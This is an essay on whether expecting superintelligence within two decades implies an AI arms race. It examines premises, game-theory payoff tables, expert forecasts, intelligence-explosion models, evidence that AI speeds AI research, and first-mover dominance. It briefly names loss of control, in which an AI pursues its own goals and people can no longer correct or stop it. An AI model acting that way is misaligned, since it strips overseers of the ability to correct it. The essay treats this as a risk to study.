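# Does an Arms Race Follow if Superintelligence Is Expected Within Two Decades?

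## The argument from near superintelligence to an arms race

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Many experts expect superintelligence within one or two decades, and many people in government and the AI field conclude that every state and company able to build it must race to do so. They reason that whoever builds it first will be able to dominate everyone else. The simplest version of the argument omits this claim about dominance and infers an arms race directly from the expectation that superintelligence will arrive within twenty years.

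The argument appears in print with almost nothing added. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, claims that the emergence of AGI within a decade "demands" a new philosophy of war. The "Free World" is to use this philosophy to win the AGI race and avert the existential risks that remain for any winner.

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't cover what the winner would get, what rivals intend or whether they could agree to hold back. Claims about these questions need separate support, and people who accept the same forecast disagree about them.

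### What the terms cover

Writers often fail to distinguish AGI from superintelligence. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, used "AGI" for systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an American official who talks in late 2026 about leading in "Super Intelligence" may mean no more than leading in AI. The phrase alone is poor evidence that Washington is trying to build a machine that outthinks everyone. The order's definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), points to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based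 system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). For the time being the order left existing legal definitions as they were, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* the day after the signing. Compliance is patchy. Giella found both terms on State Department and Energy Department pages, and California's governor told state agencies to keep the old one.

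In an arms race, rivals build up military strength in response to each other to avoid falling behind, with no fixed finish. A technology race is a competition to reach a goal first, and it ends or changes once someone does. The United States was in a technology race when it hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, the two superpowers were in an arms race, building up warheads against each other for decades.

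The difference between an arms race and a technology race affects what a state loses by waiting. A state that is somewhat behind in an arms race can usually still deter an attack, and it can try to catch up later. In a technology race with a large enough prize, coming second by a few months may be worth very little. The difference also affects how much cheating a treaty can tolerate. A treaty that caps warheads in the thousands can still work despite a little cheating, but a treaty that bans building a technology fails the first time anyone builds it.

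Superintelligence fits the technology race better, though only loosely. Weaker AI systems already have military and commercial value, so rivals want to be ahead at every stage of development. The first superintelligence might also set off a build-up of new weapons. People commonly call all of this an "AI arms race".

### How the argument took shape

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes an early version of this argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. In 2010, Chalmers described discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the US government might try to prevent human-level or superhuman AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an AI arms race once governments recognized the stakes.

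In a 2011 extended abstract, Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Stuart Armstrong compared a race to superhuman AI with the race to the atomic bomb. They worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design their own successors and progress speeds up enormously. A rival a few months behind could then be many technological generations behind, and a gap that wide might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power. They did not expect AI weapons as such to upset the balance of power, because a state slightly behind in drones can fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones. As evidence that leads of months or years are realistic, they cited the history of the bomb. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and extensive espionage helped the Soviet Union test its bomb by 1949.

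They also thought developing advanced AI would be far more dangerous than developing the bomb had been. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded from informal calculations that this was extremely improbable. For advanced AI, however, Shulman and Armstrong cited several scholars who put the risk of catastrophe, including extinction, well above trivial. A catastrophe would harm everyone, while the benefits of being first would go to one party, so each competitor has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or most cavalier powers to pull ahead. States would therefore gain more from an AI treaty than from nuclear arms control, but such a treaty would be harder to reach, because a government that secretly broke it and succeeded in building advanced AI could withstand any punishment afterwards.

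Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described the same mechanism in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, his "race dynamic" arises when several projects are close to building AI and the first stands to benefit substantially, so all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. In a later article, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom warned of competitors who "may accept higher levels of existential risk in order to accelerate progress". He worried that publishing code and research freely could tighten the competition until no project could use a time-consuming safety method and still win.

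Bostrom did not conclude from this that anyone should race. He favored collaboration that starts early, while nobody yet knows who would profit most from it. In a comment printed in the reading-group guide, Miles Brundage doubted that such a simple model matches reality. He argued that safety and capability need not conflict. A developer may spend heavily on safety for selfish reasons if customers reward careful companies, or if the most useful systems are those that work closely with people over long periods.

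Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started from much the same picture and drew the opposite conclusion. In his 165-page essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he called AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and expected superintelligence soon after, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He makes the case for racing in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, arguing that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the US-led coalition from Iraq in 1991. The 100-hour ground war in that conflict left 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He adds that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

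He thinks China can compete because it can build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and can steal the key algorithms from badly guarded American labs. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that takes the danger seriously will also see how much it could gain. Under the arms control of the 1980s, he argues, both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain the upper hand by cheating with a crash programme. A cheat could do so in AI if a lead of a few months is decisive. He therefore wants the United States to win by a wide margin, which he claims would also give it time to work on safety, and to offer China a deal once the outcome is clear.

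Much of this is conditional. Aschenbrenner writes about what China will do "if and when" its leaders wake up to AGI. He recommends planning for a full Chinese effort but concedes that the government may prove incompetent or stifle the technology with regulation.

The argument reached Congress five months after his essays. The Commission quoted above, which advises Congress on relations with China, unanimously approved its annual report in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission proposed multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority level in US defence procurement, for the necessary equipment. The recommendation includes no date for AGI and no assessment of the dangers of haste. It is also not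 binding, and it was still a proposal when two of the commissioners discussed it with Axios (2025) the following February.

### What "follows" can mean

Someone who says that an arms race follows if superintelligence is near may mean that a race could happen, that it probably will, that nothing can prevent it, or that their own side should race. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

Showing that an arms race is possible takes only a coherent account of how it would come about, which Shulman and Armstrong gave in 2011. Whether a race is likely depends on how particular governments and companies behave, and someone can be right about the technology but wrong about that. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later post on a personal blog, rates Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy above his forecasts about political coalitions, because commercial deals and looser export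 controls went against the security response he had expected from Washington. Calling the race unavoidable means claiming that no agreement, law or change of mind could stop it. Neither Shulman and Armstrong nor Bostrom, who was looking for ways to avert a race, claimed this. Aschenbrenner and the Commission were recommending what the United States should do, which requires judging which outcomes are worth which risks.

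People most easily go wrong by inferring that a race is justified because it is unavoidable, reasoning that a state must race if its rival will race whatever it does. If a second racer makes a catastrophe much more likely, a state might do better to stay out of a race it cannot prevent. Governments can also stumble into a race that none of them had good reason to run.

### The seven premises

Getting from the forecast to a race takes at least these claims:

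1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. It is near enough to affect decisions now.
3. The first to build it gains a lasting advantage.
4. Extra effort improves the chance of being first.
5. The danger of hurrying does not outweigh the gain.
6. Rivals believe this and act on it.
7. No reliable agreement is available.

Expert forecasts bear on premises 1 and 2 and say little about the rest.

Premise 3 comes in different strengths. The strongest version involves a decisive strategic advantage, which the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". A smaller first-mover advantage, the benefit of building the technology first rather than building or receiving it second, could also support a race if it lasted. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but more spending hardly changes who finishes first if one side is too far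 ahead to catch or if discoveries leak to everyone within weeks. The main danger in premise 5 is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and people can no longer correct or stop it.

Whether these premises have to be true, or only believed, depends on the conclusion. The prediction that a race will happen requires only that states believe them. Fear of a German bomb drove the early American effort, although the German programme turned out to be far from building one. The claim that a state ought to race requires premises 3, 4 and 5 to be true, or at least likely enough to act on. Tomasik noted that if belief can start a race, writing about the race may start it sooner. He judged the risk small because governments and film audiences already knew the basic idea, and he thought that early warning would leave more time to negotiate.

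The record of arms control gives some support to both sides on premise 7. Tomasik cites the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. But states have agreed to ban biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI would be especially hard to police because the research needs only skilled people and computers, with no rare radioactive material for inspectors to look for. That argument looks weaker than it did in 2011. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about training clusters that would draw 100 gigawatts of power, which a state would have trouble hiding. Stolen algorithms would be easier to hide.

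### A near technology without a race

Suppose two states, A and B, both expect a new technology in 15 years, such as a very cheap source of clean power. Its benefits will be worth 100 to each state, whoever builds it. Premises 1 and 2 hold. Either state could start a crash programme at a cost of 10, which would raise its chance of finishing first from one half to three quarters if the other did nothing. But finishing first brings no extra benefit, so the programme would only reduce the state's gain from 100 to 90, and neither state starts one. A state might still pay to have the technology sooner, but it would prefer the other state to pay, so it would not be racing. Tomasik makes the same point about AI, writing that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, "there would be no point in having the race".

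When both states hold back in this example, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

Now suppose the first to finish receives 160 and the second 40, with everything else unchanged. If both states make the same effort, each has an even chance of winning and expects 100, minus whatever it spent on a programme. A state that races alone expects 120, which is three quarters of 160 plus one quarter of 40, minus the 10 it spent. The other state expects 70. In the table, A's result comes first in each cell.

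| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 100, 100 | 70, 120 |
| A races | 120, 70 | 90, 90 |

Racing gets A 120 instead of 100 if B holds back, and 90 instead of 70 if B races, so A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 90 each, though both would have preferred the 100 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. The forecast is still 15 years, and only the division of the prize has changed.

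Now suppose that haste also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers each state's payoff by 30 as soon as any state races, and that a second racer does not increase this loss.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 100, 100 | 40, 90 |
| A races | 90, 40 | 60, 60 |

A now does best to hold back if B does (100 against 90), but still does best to race if B races (60 against 40). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust game. The first name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who go after hares instead if they doubt one another. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

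The result depends on how much danger we assume. If the second racer added another 30 of expected damage, two racing states would get 30 each. A would get 40 by holding back while B raced, so it would do better to hold back even then. The numbers are invented, but people often disagree about racing because they disagree about how dangerous haste is and how much danger a second hurried project adds.

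Defensive steps can also create distrust. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Suppose that in the stag hunt above, A builds a large computing centre to protect its networks from hackers. B cannot see what the machines are running, so it lowers its estimate of the chance that A will show restraint from 80 per cent to 50. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so B starts a crash programme. A sees the programme and starts one too. Each state ends up with 60 instead of 100, even though neither was seeking an advantage.

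## What expert forecasts establish about feasibility and dates

The evidence people cite most often for the first two premises, that superintelligence is feasible and near, is an October 2023 survey of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025) emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for a response and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about AI's future. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

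The best-known result concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They fitted a probability curve to each of 1,714 people's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047. In 2022, the same method had put the 50 per cent date at 2060.

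Another 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The average probability they gave reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

These dates are 69 years apart, and the surveys of 2016 and 2022 had a similar gap. The dates ought to be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ. Respondents to the occupation question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have brought obstacles to mind, and some may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Smaller changes of wording also mattered. People who named the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 per cent gave dates around 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed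 years implied a date around 2057.

The 2047 median is a poor guide for planning around a date. The early end of the distribution varies less with the question's wording. The 10 per cent dates under the two main wordings were 2027 and 2037. Under both wordings, researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2037.

### Forecasts from 2026

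The survey is now three years old, and newer forecasts come from quite different kinds of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). Metaculus, a forecasting website, averages the guesses of anyone who takes part, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the site's February figures. The AI Futures Project, a small group that builds mathematical models of AI progress, gives the earliest dates. Its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts sharply in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

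| Forecast | What has to happen | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026, from 80,000 Hours | "AGI", defined by four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
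| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

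The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent, and the chance by 2046, twenty years from now, is about one in three by interpolation. That is a substantial probability, but some way short of a consensus that AGI will arrive within two decades. The panel was also asked about AGI rather than superintelligence.

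The panel's experts also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of company leaders' predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the panel's results with a claim by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that superintelligence was "in sight", but that phrase gives no date and no test that could prove him wrong.

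Company leaders have forecast recent AI progress fairly well, even though they have products to sell and money to raise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The panel's own short-term forecasts also look cautious. In spring 2026 its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

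I would therefore move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, though it's hard to say by how much. Someone who forecasts benchmarks accurately may still be wrong about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. It gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

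The short forecasts are also volatile. Members of the AI Futures Project moved their medians about a year and a half earlier within one quarter, according to their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2035. Ten months later, he and his colleagues gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Forecasters should update on strong evidence, but a forecast that moves this much in a year could move back toward later dates.

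### Different milestones under one name

None of the forecasts in the table is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outperform ordinary workers at everything, including physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded physical work. Lifland and colleagues used the most demanding definition, but in their models that milestone still comes before superintelligence, which they forecast separately. Commentators often ignore the distinction. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, a critique discussed below, summarises Lifland and colleagues' forecast as "superintelligence in 2027". Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November on experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year.

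Another kind of milestone, "transformative" AI, is defined by its effects on society or the economy. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50 years. A writer's choice between these thresholds therefore shifts the forecast date by 25 years.

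The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24 per cent to one like that of agriculture and 11 per cent to one like the rise of humans. These ratings don't measure the probability of superintelligence, because AI could have as much impact as electricity without any system being superintelligent, and a laboratory could build a superintelligence before it had any effect on the economy.

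### The step from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasts of AGI bear on superintelligence only if AGI leads to superintelligence fairly quickly. The usual reason to expect this is an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for one in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then do the same.

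Whether the process speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model that economists have adapted to this question. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given stock of chips can do. Two numbers govern the growth of A:

- λ (at most 1) measures how much additional researchers help, given that some of them duplicate each other's work.
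- β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, a rise in A also increases the number of researchers. With the stock of chips held fixed, A then grows at a rate proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the power is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If β is 0.8 instead, the power is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. An explosion in this model therefore requires λ larger than β.

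The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this kind of growth can last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes his paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, as possibly among the strongest arguments on the sceptical side. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find in most fields, that a process can go no faster than its slowest part, and that hardware will run into physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller gains in performance.

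That last point depends on how performance is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. That looks slow next to the exponential increase in chip speed. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, and so no agreed answer to whether returns are diminishing. This problem affects Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks less, because a slow experiment takes just as long whichever scale is used.

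Ord has his own reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios. In the simplest models, A reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and therefore need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, however large the gain from each round. He proves that A can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many generation times add up to a finite period while the gains add up without limit.

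Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink like that. A new scaffold (the software around a model) may take seconds to design, but better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it more plausible that progress will accelerate as AI replaces human researchers, continue for a time at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

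This does little to weaken premise 2, because superintelligence needs a finite amount of progress, and growth with a fixed generation time can produce a lot of progress quickly. The more important uncertainty is where progress levels off. Ord lists several ceilings below the theoretical limits of intelligence, including the limits of neural networks and of training data. Much recent progress came from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and progress may stall on tasks without such a check.

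*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) raises a more sweeping objection with a formal proof that, under certain assumptions, no system working alone can design a more intelligent one. Those assumptions concern what the designer knows about its creation, but AI developers only partly understand how the systems they train work. The paper concludes only that an intelligence explosion is no "foregone conclusion".

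Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to test it, trust it and rebuild their work around it. They also doubt that AI could greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their interests. Slow adoption is mainly a reason to doubt premise 3, which concerns how much the first builder would gain. If AI could not greatly outperform trained people at such tasks, that would count against premise 1, at least for superintelligence as its proponents imagine it.

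The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed were also divided. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that Good's argument is broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 per cent within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60 per cent within 30 years. The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence, so people who quote it as a forecast of superintelligence leave out this further wait.

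### AI at work on AI research

Until recently, there was little data bearing on this dispute. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

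The estimate is uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

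METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

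Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had changed his mind. One of his objections is that METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but not the computing power researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of this computing power. A model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that if that supply grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no additional help from AI.

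Tadepalli also distrusts what researchers say about their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this corresponds to people working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

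The evidence on Google DeepMind is mixed. Tadepalli notes that its results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic, yet its newest Gemini models have caught up with its rivals' on public benchmarks. He takes this as evidence that help from AI does not yet decide which laboratory leads. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published a week later, on 29 November 2026, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities.

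The two views may be compatible. In that article, "recursive self-improvement" covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be useful without determining which laboratory leads. An interview remark made after a run of product releases is also weak evidence of the effect's size.

Together, this is good evidence that AI now contributes to AI research, but weak evidence about how much. It is less informative about the later steps to superintelligence. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings shouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks AI will struggle to get beyond AI research because other fields lack data. The modellers' forecasts for these later steps are also sensitive to their assumptions. On an AI Futures Project page, Lifland explains that he and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the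 skill of choosing good experiments. Replacing Kokotajlo's value for this one parameter with Lifland's lengthens the forecast time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

### What the forecasts leave open

Broad agreement among AI researchers that human-level AI is possible is evidence for premise 1, though not proof, since they know the technology and are the most likely to notice a fundamental obstacle. From 1983 to 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what we would now call AGI. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, cite this as a case of a state wrongly believing AGI was within reach. They distinguish expecting a technology from knowing how to build it. In 1932, no amount of money could have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which engineering problems to spend it on. Writing in 2020, they took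 the absence of multibillion-dollar AI laboratories as a sign that AGI was at a similar stage. Investors have since provided the billions, so that sign is gone, but they may also be wrong about how close AGI is.

A forecast may also assume the race it is supposed to justify. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that its dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Some of the project's members had assumed this earlier without making it clear to readers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. This condition is milder, but a respondent could reasonably have taken it to exclude a long moratorium.

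Suppose that superintelligence would arrive in 2029 if everyone hurries and in 2045 if the leading states hold back. An official who says "it is coming in 2029, so we must hurry" is using the result of hurrying as the reason to hurry. Whether to hurry depends on both dates and on whether rivals would hold back too, which no technical forecast can settle. Forecasts without an explicit condition have some of this problem too, because they extrapolate from years in which competing companies spent heavily on chips and researchers. The trend would slow if that spending stopped.

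*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Continuing at full speed is therefore a choice that people could reverse, although the researchers' preference doesn't make a slowdown likely.

### How much of the two premises survives

If the shortest forecasts are right and nobody slows down, premises 1 and 2 hold. That makes the question urgent but doesn't settle what to do. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause and governments should then negotiate an international agreement. Aschenbrenner also expected AGI by about 2027, but concluded that the United States should win the race by a wide margin. Lifland and colleagues disagree with Aschenbrenner about the later premises.

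Someone who accepts only that the forecasts might be right can still hold weaker versions of both premises, and these are much harder to reject. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane that 30 per cent of experts expect to explode. Nobody would wait for the experts to agree before taking that warning seriously. A one-in-three chance of AGI within twenty years is likewise enough to affect decisions now, particularly about power stations, chip factories and treaties, which take years to complete.

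The possibility of superintelligence within two decades supports some decisions better than others. Protecting laboratories from theft or learning to verify an agreement would be useful across a wide range of arrival dates. Cutting safety tests to save three months makes sense only if the technology is near, rivals are almost level and being first brings a large advantage. A government considering such cuts also needs to know how likely superintelligence is to arrive in each of the next few years, which can't be worked out from a median date alone.

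## Whether the first to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage

Expecting superintelligence soon leads to a contest only if coming first is worth much more than coming second. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list four assumptions behind the view that a state should race: AGI is feasible soon; a state gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its rivals don't; a country's security depends on who holds that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will. They treat the decisive advantage as essential. They point out that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because no level of GDP would end it. A winner who can't dominate everyone else is also less frightening, since the losers can resist together and may catch up.

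### Possible, obtainable and desirable

Advocates of racing tend to run several claims about dominance together. Mateusz separates them in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post he wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis:

- It is possible to build AI that would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- The United States can build such AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify a major investment.
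- It would be good for the United States to be the first to gain such an advantage.

The claim of possibility is the easiest to accept, because it sets no date and no limit on difficulty. An army with the technology of 2100 could presumably defeat any army of today, but that gives no government a reason to start a crash programme now. The claim about what the United States can build needs much more evidence, including evidence of how large the country's lead is and how long it would last. People can doubt this claim and still consider AI extremely dangerous. As Mateusz notes, an AI system might be able to destabilise civilisation but not to tilt the world order reliably in one country's favour.

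Whether American dominance would be good depends on whom it is meant to benefit. Mateusz finds that its advocates, when pressed, usually say American or democratic values, or humanity in general. He warns that the power might go to a small group of officials and AI developers and corrupt them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state could have a selfish reason to race even if its victory were bad for everyone else. To justify the race morally, the state's supporters would have to show that the world would be much better off if it won.

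Even if all three claims are true, racing could still be a mistake, because other states will react. Advocates of racing must therefore also claim that trying to build such AI is the best bet for the United States even if the attempt provokes its rivals, a claim Mateusz calls "race optimality."

### The steps from a lead to dominance

The route that Aschenbrenner and others describe has five steps, and each has its own conditions:

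1. One state or company gets months ahead. Its lead has to cover the abilities that matter, and rivals must be unable to copy or steal the result.
2. Its AI speeds up AI research. Good ideas must not become harder to find too quickly, and people must stay in control of the AI.
3. The gap widens. The leader has to improve faster than the followers can catch up.
4. The leader turns better AI into military or economic power. Its factories, armed forces and government have to absorb the technology while the gap is still open.
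5. Rivals can't respond. Their nuclear weapons, spies and saboteurs all have to fail, and the leader has to be willing to use its power to keep them behind.

If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is about one in three. The numbers are invented, but a government could doubt every step this much and still face a risk of domination that it couldn't ignore.

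### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In its figures from before July 2026, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

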